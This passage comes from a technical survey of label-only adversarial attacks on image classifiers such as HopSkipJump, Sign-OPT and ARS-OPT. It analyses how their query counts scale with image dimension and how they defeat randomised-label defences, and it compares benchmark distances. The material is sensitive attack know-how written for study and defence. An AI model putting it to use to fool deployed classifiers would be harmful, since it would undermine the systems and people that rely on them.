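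cosine between the expected estimate and the gradient ≥ 1 − 9*L*²δ²*d*² / (8‖∇*S*‖²)

where ‖∇*S*‖ is the length of the gradient at *x*. The ratio ‖∇*S*‖/*L* is a length, and the boundary at *x* cannot bend more sharply than a circle of that radius. If we call it *R*, the right-hand side is 1 − (9/8)(δ*d*/*R*)². As δ goes to zero the bias disappears. To keep the same guarantee for larger images, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/*d*, which is why Chen and colleagues divide the distance by *d*.

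With that choice, *d* drops out and the guarantee depends only on how the distance compares with *R*. If *R* is about 2.4 times the distance, the typical radius in Sun's untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the cosine is at least 0.80. For the much sharper bends Sun measured in targeted attacks, the formula gives a lower bound far below −1, which is too low to guarantee anything. The estimate may still be good, because the proof assumes the worst case for every probe whose label the curvature could affect.

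δ has a lower limit because the binary search never puts *x* exactly on the boundary. Like the Boundary Attack's random moves, the probes run almost parallel to the boundary, and a probe of length δ typically moves only about δ/√*d* perpendicular to it. If the gap between *x* and the boundary is much wider than that, almost every probe returns the same label, so the probes provide almost no information. Chen and colleagues' formula implies that when the gap is three times δ/√*d*, fewer than 1% of the probes reach the other side.

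The gap is at most the search tolerance θ times the distance, and the attack needs it to be no more than about δ/√*d*. Since δ is distance/*d*, θ has to be about *d*^(−3/2). In the ℓ∞ version, the gap can be √*d* times as long in ℓ2 distance as in ℓ∞ distance, so θ has to be √*d* times smaller, or about *d*^(−2). Reaching this precision takes few queries, and Chen and colleagues describe the number as depending logarithmically on dimension.

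The resulting probes change the image extremely little. At a distance of 10 on a 224×224 image, δ is about 0.00007, and a typical pixel value changes by less than one five-millionth of its range. Rounding the values to save them in an ordinary image file would erase the change.

It is unclear whether δ has to be so small. Chen and colleagues tested probe distances on CIFAR-10 from a hundredth of their proposed value to a hundred times it, and the proposed value gave the highest average cosine between estimated and true gradients. But Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, increased δ from distance/*d* to the distance itself and found that the attack's results hardly changed. They loosened the search tolerance in proportion, whereas Chen and colleagues seem to have varied δ alone. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured the final perturbation, which may be less sensitive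 to δ than the cosine is. For their own attack on CIFAR-10, they chose a δ of 0.55 times the distance, about 1,700 times HopSkipJump's value.

A rough calculation shows why probes can be much larger than Theorem 2 requires. A boundary of radius *R* bends away from its tangent by about δ²/(2*R*) over a distance δ. This exceeds the probe's typical movement across the boundary, δ/√*d*, only when δ is above 2*R*/√*d*. On CIFAR-10 that is about *R*/28, compared with about *R*/3,072 under Theorem 2. Real boundaries also bend much less in most directions than in the worst one, so even larger probes may work. Shrinking δ in proportion to 1/*d* is therefore safe but probably unnecessary, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested only small images.

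### Why subtract the mean label

Even with a tight search tolerance, the gap and the curvature can make the labels uneven. If 75 of 100 probes return +1, the simple estimate adds 50 more random directions than it subtracts, and this excess contributes mostly noise. Subtracting the mean label gives the 75 +1 labels a weight of 0.5 and the 25 −1 labels a weight of −1.5, so the weights add up to zero.

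Theorem 3 states that the subtraction lowers the variance of the estimate when the expected label, *m*, is large compared with 1/√*B*, or 0.1 for 100 probes. Its conclusion has the form

variance with subtraction < (1 − ψ) × variance without it

For many probes, the saving ψ works out to about *m*², where *m* is the expected label. A 75:25 split gives an expected label of 0.5 and saves about a quarter of the variance, and a 90:10 split saves about 64%. With an even split, the subtraction makes almost no difference. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, it helped most when δ was badly chosen, as one would expect.

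### What a few wrong labels do

HopSkipJump assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so it works poorly against defences that add randomness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed a random 5% of a digit classifier's labels, and the median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022 per value (the ℓ2 distance divided by √*d*). When they changed 10%, it rose to 0.036.

Binary search is the weak point because one wrong answer can send it into the wrong half of the line. A search on these small digit images takes about 15 queries, so if 5% of labels are altered, roughly half of all searches contain at least one altered label. At 224×224, with 26 queries per search, about three quarters would contain one. If the search ends far from the boundary, the probes that follow are wasted too.

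Sending every query three times and taking the majority answer reduced the perturbation to 0.007 at 5% noise, but only to 0.013 at 10%, and about tripled the number of queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' own version, PopSkipJump, estimates how noisy the answers are during the search and adjusts the number of probes to match. It kept the perturbation at 0.006 at both noise levels with about a third more queries than HopSkipJump. Randomness of this kind therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but offers little lasting protection.

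### The 2019 experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (28×28 greyscale digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same image size as CIFAR-10, but 100 classes) and ImageNet photographs at 224×224. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of the three smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet, taken from ten classes. Each attack could use up to 25,000 queries. Untargeted attacks started from the original image mixed with just enough random noise to fool the classifier. Targeted attacks started from a random image of a random target class. Every method compared received the same target class and starting image.

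The table gives median ℓ2 distances on two ResNets, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet.

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
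| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In all four tasks, HopSkipJump got slightly closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. By this measure, the estimate cut the number of queries by at least three quarters on both small and large images, but large images remained much harder to attack than small ones.

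HopSkipJump's advantage was even larger in ℓ∞ distance. After 1,000 untargeted queries on CIFAR-10, about 70% of its images were within 8/255 of the original in every pixel value. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient method with full access to the network, gives an idea of how much smaller HopSkipJump's distances could have been. Its average targeted distance was 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. HopSkipJump matched it on CIFAR-10 within 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but on ImageNet its median targeted distance after 20,000 queries was about 11 times the Carlini–Wagner average. Chen and colleagues note that the untargeted version reached a similar distance to Carlini–Wagner in 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but untargeted attacks are easier than the targeted ones Carlini–Wagner was measured on.

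Later ImageNet tests gave less favourable results for untargeted attacks. Reza and colleagues' median distances on 1,000 images were higher than the 2019 medians at all three query budgets, and about twice as high at 20,000 queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports mean distances on one network of 37.8 after 1,000 queries, 9.0 after 5,000 and 5.6 after 10,000. Means are usually higher than medians because a few difficult images pull them up. For targeted attacks on the same network, the mean distances were 61.5 after 1,000 queries, 23.9 after 5,000 and 8.9 after 20,000, somewhat lower than the 2019 medians.

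The 2025 results also differed greatly between networks. After 2,000 untargeted queries, the mean was 19.4 on this network and 44.5 on Inception-v4. Image size may explain part of the gap, since Inception-v4 usually takes 299×299-pixel images. Chen and colleagues had found little difference between two types of network on CIFAR images and concluded that structure has little influence. That conclusion now looks too general.

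HopSkipJump works even where the theorems don't apply. Chen and colleagues converted every pixel of the digit images to pure black or white, then classified the images with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. This classifier has no useful gradient, and its boundary is a set of sharp steps. With the black-white threshold at the middle of the pixel range, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 in 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

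On a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11% of images within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, even with 50,000 queries. A gradient attack succeeded on 7.4%, so the low rate seems to reflect the network's resistance rather than a shortage of queries. Chen and colleagues also point out that all label-only attacks need answers close to the boundary. An operator could exploit this weakness by restricting queries there, or by having the classifier answer "unknown" when its confidence is low.

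### The attack that had not finished

Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump converged quickly on the digits but had not converged on ImageNet when it reached its limit of 25,000 queries. They conjecture that the number of queries needed is related to the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary.

Their median distances fit this. Between 5,000 and 20,000 untargeted queries, the distance fell by 11% on the digits (*d* = 784), 38% on CIFAR-10 (*d* = 3,072) and 63% on ImageNet (*d* = 150,528), so the extra queries helped more on larger images. But the networks, the kinds of picture and the number of classes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

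CIFAR-100 gives some evidence about the effect of the number of classes, because it has ten times as many as CIFAR-10 at the same image size. On the same type of network, the untargeted attack was no slower on CIFAR-100. It reached 0.08 after 5,000 queries, compared with 0.21 on CIFAR-10, and then improved by only about a quarter. The targeted attack was slower, with a median of 0.92 after 5,000 queries compared with 0.41 on CIFAR-10. The number of classes may therefore explain part of the slow targeted progress on ImageNet, but it explains the untargeted results poorly.

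Curvature does not seem to be the main cause of those either, since Reza and colleagues found that untargeted boundaries on ImageNet are only slightly curved. On a flat boundary with exact estimates, five iterations would bring the attack almost to the minimum distance. HopSkipJump completes about five iterations in its first 1,000 queries, but its median distance was then still 9.75, more than 11 times what it reached later. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the estimates, because each uses only 100 to 220 probes to find a direction in 150,528 dimensions.

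## Why a direction estimate costs more as dimension grows

HopSkipJump estimates the normal to the decision boundary by averaging random directions, after reversing those whose probes return the original class. The accuracy of this average depends on the number of probes, *B*, divided by the input dimension, *d*. An image with 49 times as many values therefore needs 49 times as many probes for an equally good estimate. A short calculation for a flat boundary shows why, and also shows how much an attack can gain from a bad estimate.

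### How accurate an average of probes is

Suppose the attack probes from a point exactly on a flat boundary. Each probe direction is a unit vector with a small component normal to the boundary and a much larger component parallel to it.

The component along the normal has an average magnitude of √(2/(π*d*)), or about 0.8/√*d*, and the label gives its sign. Once the attack has reversed the directions labelled −1, all *B* components point the same way and sum to about *B* × √(2/(π*d*)). The parts along the boundary have lengths close to 1 and point in unrelated directions. In many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the squared lengths of these parts add up and their sum has a length of about √*B*.

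The useful part of the total thus grows in proportion to *B*, and the noise only in proportion to √*B*. Let ρ be the squared length of the useful part divided by that of the noise. Then

ρ = 2*B*/(π*d*) and cosine² ≈ ρ/(1 + ρ)

where the cosine measures the agreement between the estimate and the true normal. With 100 probes, the noise has length 10 at every image size. The useful part has length 1.44 at 32×32, 0.21 at 224×224 and 0.045 for a 1024×1024 colour image, which has 3,145,728 values. The cosines are 0.14, 0.021 and 0.0045, so the estimates are about 82, 88.8 and 89.7 degrees away from the true normal.

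Solving for *B* gives the number of probes for a chosen cosine:

*B* ≈ (π*d*/2) × cosine²/(1 − cosine²)

| Cosine | 32×32 | 224×224 | 1024×1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 2,400 | 50,000 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 9,900 | 206,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 79,000 | 1.65 million |
| 0.9 | 20,600 | 1.01 million | 21.1 million |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived this formula to calculate how many probes PopSkipJump needs on a noisy classifier. They proved it for the limit in which *B* and *d* grow together, and compared it with simulations in which both ranged from 10 to 10,000. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) reached nearly the same result by assuming that the probes are exactly perpendicular. They proved that the expected cosine is a constant times √(*B*/*d*), and calculated that the expected cosine is about 0.02 for 100 probes at 224×224. Their theorem also covers probes confined to fewer dimensions.

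The attack would need most of its probes even if the model returned scores. Suppose each probe returned the exact slope of the score difference *S* in its direction, and the attack weighted the directions by their slopes instead of by +1 or −1. Then ρ would be *B*/*d* instead of 2*B*/(π*d*), and the attack would need only about a third fewer probes. Scores help much more when the attacker can make about *d* queries, because *d* + 1 scores are enough to compute the whole gradient, while *d* + 1 labels give a cosine of only 0.62.

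If a share ε of the labels is wrong, a direction estimate needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes, according to the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. This factor does not depend on *d*. It is 1.23 when 5% of the labels are wrong and 1.56 when 10% are.

### Linear or logarithmic

Chen and colleagues write that their settings lead to "a logarithmic dependence on dimension for the number of model queries". This sentence concludes their argument about the binary search and is correct for that part of the attack, so it does not contradict the table. Doubling the width and height of an image adds only three queries to the search, which takes 18 queries at 32×32, 26 at 224×224 and 33 at 1024×1024.

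An imprecise search would make the probes less informative. If the gap between the starting point and the boundary equals δ/√*d*, the distance a probe typically moves perpendicular to the boundary, the simple average needs 2.7 times as many probes to reach the same cosine as it would from a point on the boundary. If the gap is twice as wide, the factor rises to 55. Subtracting the mean label reduces these factors to about 1.5 and 5.

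If the attack used its tolerance for 32×32 images on a 224×224 image, the gap could be 343 times as wide as δ/√*d*, and almost every probe would return the same label. The attack prevents this by using eight extra binary-search queries.

None of this determines how many probes the attack needs. Theorem 2 in the HopSkipJump paper puts no condition on *B*, and the algorithm's formula for *B* does not contain *d*. If the first step succeeds, the first iteration takes about 119 queries at 32×32, 127 at 224×224 and 134 at 1024×1024. The number of queries per iteration grows logarithmically, but the cosine falls from 0.14 to 0.0045 over the same range. Keeping the cosine fixed would make the number of queries grow in proportion to *d*.

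### What a poor direction still achieves

HopSkipJump makes progress even with direction estimates 88.8 degrees away from the boundary's normal, because the line from the original image to the current one also starts out almost parallel to the boundary.

Let *D* be the current distance from the original, and *A* the angle between the normal and the line from the original to the current image. CGBA searches the plane that contains this line and the estimated direction. Only the part of the estimate at right angles to the line matters, because the rest only moves the image towards or away from the original. Let *c* be the cosine between this part and the corresponding part of the normal. While *A* is close to 90 degrees, *c* is almost equal to the cosine in the table.

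If the image moves sideways by a distance *s* in this direction, it goes *c* × *s* × sin *A* deeper into the wrong class. Each unit of movement towards the original uses up cos *A* of that depth. The sideways move therefore pays for an inward move of *c* × *s* × tan *A*. In the plane, the boundary is a straight line with this slope, and its nearest point to the original is at distance

*D*/√(1 + *c*² tan² *A*)

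If *c* is 1, this equals *D* cos *A*, the shortest distance to the boundary. If *c* is 0, the attack gains nothing.

Suppose the image is at distance 30 from the original and the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from it, so tan *A* is about 30. The table shows the results of using 100 probes from that image. The last column uses HopSkipJump's own first step, of length *D*, instead of the best step.

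| Image | Cosine | Length of best step | Distance after best step | Distance after HopSkipJump's first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0.14 | 4.3 × *D* | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| 224×224 | 0.021 | 0.62 × *D* | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| 1024×1024 | 0.0045 | 0.13 × *D* | 29.7 | 37.4 |

At 1024×1024, HopSkipJump's first step would make the perturbation larger, because it is more than seven times too long for such a poor direction estimate. The algorithm would not shorten this step, because if the boundary is flat, the new image still fools the classifier.

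For comparison, Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) prove in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* that a single random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/*d*. At 224×224, following one would reduce the distance from 30 to about 29.9. An estimate from 100 probes has a squared cosine of about 64/*d*, worth roughly 64 random directions. SurFree and Triangle Attack usually need at least two queries to try one direction, so the estimate should be the better use of queries from the start. But when Reza and colleagues gave SurFree and CGBA the same 84,672 dimensions, SurFree was still ahead after 1,000 queries. The flat-boundary calculation evidently leaves out something about the early stage of an attack.

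### Fast at first, slow later

In the formula for the best step, tan *A* multiplies the effect of a poor cosine. As the attack gets closer to the original image, tan *A* shrinks, so the same number of probes reduces the distance by a smaller fraction. At 224×224, with the nearest boundary point 1 away from the original, 100 probes reduce a distance of 30 by 15%, but a distance of 3 by only 0.15%.

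Part of this slowdown comes from *c* itself. As *A* decreases, less of the normal lies at right angles to the line from the original, while the noise in the estimate stays the same. Allowing for this, *c*² is ρ sin² *A*/(1 + ρ sin² *A*). Putting this into the formula for the best step gives a simple rule for one iteration:

1/tan² *A* (after) = 1/tan² *A* (before) + 2*B*/(π*d*)

Each probe therefore adds the same amount, 2/(π*d*), to 1/tan² *A*. After *N* probes in total, an attack that began far from the original is at a distance of about

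shortest distance × √(1 + π*d*/(2*N*))

While *N* is small compared with *d*, the distance falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, so halving it takes four times as many probes. Once *N* is well above *d*, more probes reduce the distance very little. At 224×224, about 2,400 probes bring the image within ten times the shortest distance, and 79,000 within twice. These probe counts match the table of cosines because a boundary point at *k* times the shortest distance lies in a direction whose cosine with the normal is 1/*k*.

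The rule also implies that it doesn't matter how an attack divides its probes between iterations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found this in practice when they multiplied HopSkipJump's probes per iteration by up to five. Each iteration then made more progress, but progress per query looked the same. An attacker therefore can't avoid the extra queries a large image requires by changing how many probes go into each estimate.

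The median distances that Chen and colleagues reported for untargeted attacks provide a rough test. The flat-boundary rule predicts how much the distance should fall between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, without any need to know the shortest distance. (The calculation counts every query as a probe, which is nearly true.)

| Images | *d* | Predicted fall | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 8% | 11% |
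| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 21% | 38% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 48% | 63% |

The rule predicts the right order and explains why extra queries helped most on ImageNet. But the measured distance fell by more than predicted in all three cases, even though HopSkipJump does not take the best possible steps. Earlier in the attack, between 1,000 and 5,000 queries on ImageNet, the rule predicts a fall of 55%, but the measured distance fell by 76%. Real classifiers are therefore somewhat easier to attack than a single flat boundary would be.

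### What curvature changes

Curvature affects the estimate of the normal less than Theorem 2 suggests. Li and colleagues proved that it lowers the expected cosine to no less than

2(1 − (δ/2*R*)²)^((*d* − 1)/2) − 1

times the flat-boundary value, where δ is the probe distance and *R* is the length that limits how sharply the boundary can bend. With HopSkipJump's small δ, even bends as sharp as those Sun typically measured in targeted attacks on ImageNet cost the estimate at most about 0.1% of its cosine at 224×224. To halve the cosine, *R* would have to be about one six-hundredth of the distance.

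Theorem 2 bounds only the bias, which matters once an attack uses enough probes to make the random error small. With 100 probes on a large image, the random error is much larger than the bias.

Curvature affects the step after the estimate more than the estimate itself. At 224×224, the best step from a distance of 30 is 0.62 times that distance. Sun's typical radius of curvature for untargeted attacks is 2.4 times the distance, and a boundary with that radius bends away from its tangent by about 0.08 times the distance over such a step. The predicted gain is only 0.15 times the distance, so even this gentle curvature can increase or reduce it by about half.

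The gain is larger if the boundary bends towards the original and smaller if it bends away. An untargeted attack can also reach the closer boundary of a different class. Bends towards the original and closer boundaries of other classes probably explain why the measured distances fell faster than predicted.

### Optimisation from one-bit answers

*S* is zero at a boundary point, so an attacker who probes from there learns from the label whether *S* is higher or lower at the probe. Mathematicians have studied how many comparisons of this kind it takes to find the lowest point of a function whose values are hidden.

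Cai and colleagues trace the analysis of this problem to Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, who studied smooth, bowl-shaped functions and allowed some comparisons to be wrong. If every comparison is correct with the same probability, above one half, an algorithm that adjusts one coordinate at a time needs a number of comparisons proportional to *d*, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that any algorithm that uses only comparisons needs at least on the order of *d* comparisons in the worst case.

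The first of these results is an upper bound, which guarantees that one particular algorithm needs no more than a certain number of queries, though it may need far fewer. Cai and colleagues cite an upper bound proportional to *d*³ for Sign-OPT, for example, but its actual number of queries may grow more slowly. A lower bound applies to every algorithm, but usually only for the hardest function of a given kind, so a particular classifier may be easier.

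*Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?* (Ye and Chang, 2025) shows how loose an upper bound can be. It studies algorithms that receive the function's value, not just a comparison, and use one new value per step. For smooth, convex functions, the earlier bound for one of these algorithms was proportional to *d*³. Ye and Chang reduced it to *d* by improving the proof and changing only the distribution of random directions in the algorithm. The best bounds they list for algorithms that use two values per step are also proportional to *d*. This agrees with the comparison of labels and slopes above, where exact values saved only about a third of the probes.

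The number of queries needed can grow more slowly than *d* if the gradient is concentrated in relatively few of its *d* components. SCOBO, an algorithm introduced by Cai and colleagues, makes this assumption. Formally, the sum of the components' absolute values must be at most √*s* times the gradient's length, for some *s* much smaller than *d*. Any gradient with only *s* non-zero components meets this condition.

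SCOBO sends random probes as HopSkipJump does, then looks for the direction that best agrees with the labels among those that satisfy the condition. Without the condition, the best direction would be HopSkipJump's simple average. With it, the number of comparisons needed for a fixed accuracy is proportional to *s* × log(2*d*/*s*). If *s* is 1,000, going from 32×32 to 224×224 multiplies this number by about 3 instead of 49, and going from there to 1024×1024 multiplies it by another 1.5 instead of 21.

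This advantage disappears if the gradient is spread over the whole image. When its components look like independent draws from a bell curve, *s* is about 0.64 × *d*, so the bound again grows in proportion to *d*. The guarantee for SCOBO also assumes a convex function, which a classifier's score difference generally is not. Looking for a concentrated gradient does not require convexity, however.

### A minimum for every attack

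In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) derive a lower bound on the number of queries by counting how many different results an attack can produce. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data. After at most *q* label queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for perturbing every input by no more than ε. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as the best rule would.

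Each query has two possible answers, so *q* queries can produce at most 2^*q* sequences of answers, each leading to one rule. If no rule succeeds against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attack that nearly always succeeds needs about a million rules, and so at least 20 queries. When the boundary is more unpredictable, each rule can defeat fewer classifiers and the attacker needs more queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this unpredictability as the entropy of the boundary.

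The same counting works for a flat boundary whose normal is equally likely to point in any direction. The probability that a fixed direction has a cosine of at least 0.2 with the normal is less than 0.96^((*d* − 1)/2), which is about one in 2^90 at *d* = 3,072. An attack that nearly always finds such a direction therefore needs at least about 90 answers at 32×32, 4,430 at 224×224 and 92,600 at 1024×1024, however it chooses its queries. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to a boundary point at five times the shortest distance, so this lower bound also applies to the Boundary Attack and SurFree, which never estimate the normal.

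HopSkipJump's average needs about 200, 9,900 and 206,000 probes for the same cosine, or 2.2 times the minimum. A better way to choose probes or combine labels could therefore at best roughly halve the number of probes needed for a rough estimate. Accurate estimates leave more room for improvement. For a cosine of 0.9 at 224×224, the average needs about a million probes, while the minimum is about 180,000.

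An attacker can do better than this only by knowing something about the direction in advance, for example that normals consist mainly of smooth patterns. This knowledge makes some directions more likely than others, which lowers the minimum number of queries.

Głuch and Urbanke apply their bound to a task in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. A simple type of neural network learns an ellipsoid as the boundary between them, and makes errors where part of a sphere falls on the wrong side of the ellipsoid. When they model the region of errors as a single cap in a random position on a sphere, the number of queries needed is proportional to *d*, and they give an attack that achieves this. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Because about *d*² numbers describe an ellipsoid completely, they expect around *d*² queries to be enough.

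Another example shows that the minimum number of queries can be high even when *d* is tiny. The inputs are points on two parallel line segments in a plane, so *d* is 2. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the class of the closest training example, which makes its boundary irregular everywhere. The number of queries needed to attack it grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a straight line instead, two binary searches are enough to locate it approximately, regardless of the number of training examples.

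All these bounds concern finding adversarial examples. Proving that an image has none within a given distance can be much harder. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) shows that even for some simple kinds of classifier, no finite number of label queries can prove this. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust, especially if the query budget was small compared with *d*.

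## Searching over directions from the original image

HopSkipJump and CGBA move from point to point along the decision boundary. Another family of label-only attacks measures everything from the original image. For any direction, these attacks can find the *ray distance*, *g*, which is how far one must go from the original before the class changes. If *x*₀ is the original image and θ is a list of *d* numbers with length ‖θ‖,

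*g*(θ) = the smallest λ above zero for which *x*₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ fools the classifier

The attack then looks for the direction with the smallest *g*.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, posed the problem this way because an optimiser has no slope to follow when it sees only labels. But the ray distance usually changes gradually as the direction turns, even if the classifier is a set of decision trees whose output changes in jumps.

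On a flat boundary, *g* is the shortest distance to the boundary divided by the cosine of the angle between θ and the normal. Minimising *g* therefore means finding the normal, so the minimum numbers of answers calculated for that task also apply here.

### OPT and Sign-OPT

Cheng and colleagues' attack, OPT, measures *g* by binary search. For the first direction, it moves outwards in equal steps until the class changes, then repeatedly halves the last step. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so OPT starts from the last known distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two tested points.

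To decide how to turn, OPT draws a random direction *u* and measures *g* at θ and at θ + β*u*, with β = 0.005. This gives

slope estimate = *u* × (*g*(θ + β*u*) − *g*(θ))/β

OPT averages 20 such estimates, multiplies the average by a step size η and subtracts the result from θ. It chooses η by trying several values.

It is unclear whether this improved on the Boundary Attack. On ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distance of 4.7 for OPT and 6.0 for the Boundary Attack after roughly 125,000 queries. But *Sign-OPT* later tested both attacks on the same type of network and found that, after 30,000 queries, OPT came within 3.0 of the original for 14% of images, while the Boundary Attack did so for 17%.

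OPT uses most of its queries to measure how much *g* changes in each random direction. This is inefficient because knowing the exact slopes, rather than just their signs, reduces the number of directions needed by only about a third. Even if each measurement took ten queries, OPT would need more than six times as many queries as an attack that uses only signs to reach the same accuracy.

Sign-OPT settles for the sign, which takes one query. Suppose *g*(θ) is 10. The attack tests the image at distance 10 in the direction θ + β*u*. If the classifier gets it wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction and the sign is −1. Otherwise the sign is +1. With *B* random directions the update is

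θ ← θ − η × (1/*B*) Σ sign_b *u*_b

after which the attack measures the new *g* by binary search. It uses 200 probes per update.

These probes are similar to HopSkipJump's. Turning the direction slightly while keeping the distance the same moves the image away from the boundary point, at right angles to the line from the original. The label then shows whether that move leads into the wrong class. The accuracy formula is therefore the same, and 200 probes give a cosine of about 0.20 at 32×32 and 0.029 at 224×224. This helps explain why Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries on small images.

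Sign-OPT needed far fewer queries than OPT. After 30,000 queries on ResNet-50, Sign-OPT had found adversarial examples within a distance of 3.0 of the original for 50% of images, compared with 14% for OPT. After 160,000 queries, the figures were 90% and 34%.

*Sign-OPT* also tested a variant called SVM-OPT, which looks for a direction that agrees with all 200 signs instead of averaging them. The two performed almost identically. This fits the counting argument, which allows at most a twofold saving when the estimate is rough.

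### How *d* enters the guarantees

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the gradient of *g* changes smoothly, OPT needs at most on the order of *d*/δ² iterations for the squared length of this gradient, averaged over the iterations, to fall to δ². The proof requires β to shrink in proportion to 1/*d*, so the binary searches must be more precise on larger images, but this adds only a logarithmic number of queries. If *g* is continuous but has kinks, the bound rises to the order of *d*²/δ³.

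For Sign-OPT, the corresponding theorem bounds the expected length of the gradient after *T* iterations by a constant times

√(*d*/*T*) + *d*/√*B*

More iterations do not reduce *d*/√*B*. To keep the whole bound fixed as images grow, *T* must grow in proportion to *d* and *B* in proportion to *d*², so the total number of queries grows as *d*³. Cai and colleagues cite this upper bound.

The bound is far too pessimistic. With 200 probes at 224×224, *d*/√*B* is about 10,600, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing, yet the attack works. In *Sign-OPT*'s experiments, the number of probes per update affects how quickly the attack converges but not the final distance.

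### ARS-OPT: the same probes with momentum

Sign-OPT discards each estimate after using it once. ARS-OPT, the attack introduced in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), adds momentum, a running record of past steps. It stores the current direction θ and a second direction *m*, which starts equal to θ and accumulates the updates.

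Each iteration begins by mixing the two into a lookahead direction, (1 − α)θ + α*m*. The attack sends *q* sign probes around this direction and combines them into an estimate *v*. It then measures the slope of *g* along *v* with binary searches, as OPT would, and multiplies *v* by this slope to get a step *s*. The updates are

θ ← lookahead direction − *s*/*L*

*m* ← *m* − (ζ/α) × *s*/*A*

Here *L* is a limit on how fast the gradient of *g* can change, and α and ζ follow from formulas in the convergence proof. *A* is the expected squared cosine between *v* and the true gradient:

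*A* = (1 + 2(*q* − 1)/π)/*d*

A noisy estimate captures only a fraction *A* of the gradient on average. Dividing by *A* makes *m* correct on average, though still noisy.

If *g* is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), the expected gap between the attack's final *g* and the smallest possible *g* is at most

constant/(1 + *k* × *A* × *T*)²

where *k* depends on *L* and on a starting value. The gap shrinks like 1/*T*², whereas Xu and colleagues prove a rate of (ln *T*)/*T* for Sign-OPT. But *A* × *T* is roughly 2*qT*/(π*d*), and *qT* is the total number of sign probes. If *L* and the other constants stay the same, an image with 49 times as many values still needs 49 times as many probes. Momentum makes each extra iteration worth more without weakening the dependence on *d*.

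The theorem also assumes that *g* is convex, which can't be exactly true. If a long θ has a large *g* and a very short one has a small *g*, their midpoint points almost the same way as the long one, so its *g* is almost as large. Convexity would require the midpoint's *g* to be no more than the average of the two values. The proof is therefore a guide to how the method might behave, but it doesn't guarantee that behavior on real classifiers.

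Xu and colleagues compared ARS-OPT with 13 other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-v4 at 299×299 and a Swin Transformer at 224×224. The table shows mean ℓ2 distances after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Tangent Attack is the refinement of HopSkipJump that searches along a tangent line, and Biased Boundary Attack is the attack from *Guessing Smart*. Some attacks had an advantage because they searched fewer dimensions or used surrogate models. For attacks run with both one and two surrogates, the table shows the results with two.

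| Attack | Help | Inception, untargeted | Inception, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Tangent Attack | none | 11.69 | 17.32 | 10.51 | 12.89 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| GeoDA | none | 9.69 | – | 19.12 | – |
| Evolutionary Attack | none | 10.84 | 15.61 | 15.74 | 16.56 |
| SurFree | none | 13.82 | 23.15 | 13.06 | 18.73 |
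| ARS-OPT | none | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| AHA | fewer dimensions | 8.52 | 8.12 | 17.02 | 13.72 |
| QEBA | fewer dimensions | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | fewer dimensions | 4.10 | 11.56 | 7.81 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT-S | fewer dimensions | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| SQBA | surrogate | 7.42 | – | 7.56 | – |
| Biased Boundary Attack | surrogate | 14.19 | 22.63 | 14.08 | 15.98 |
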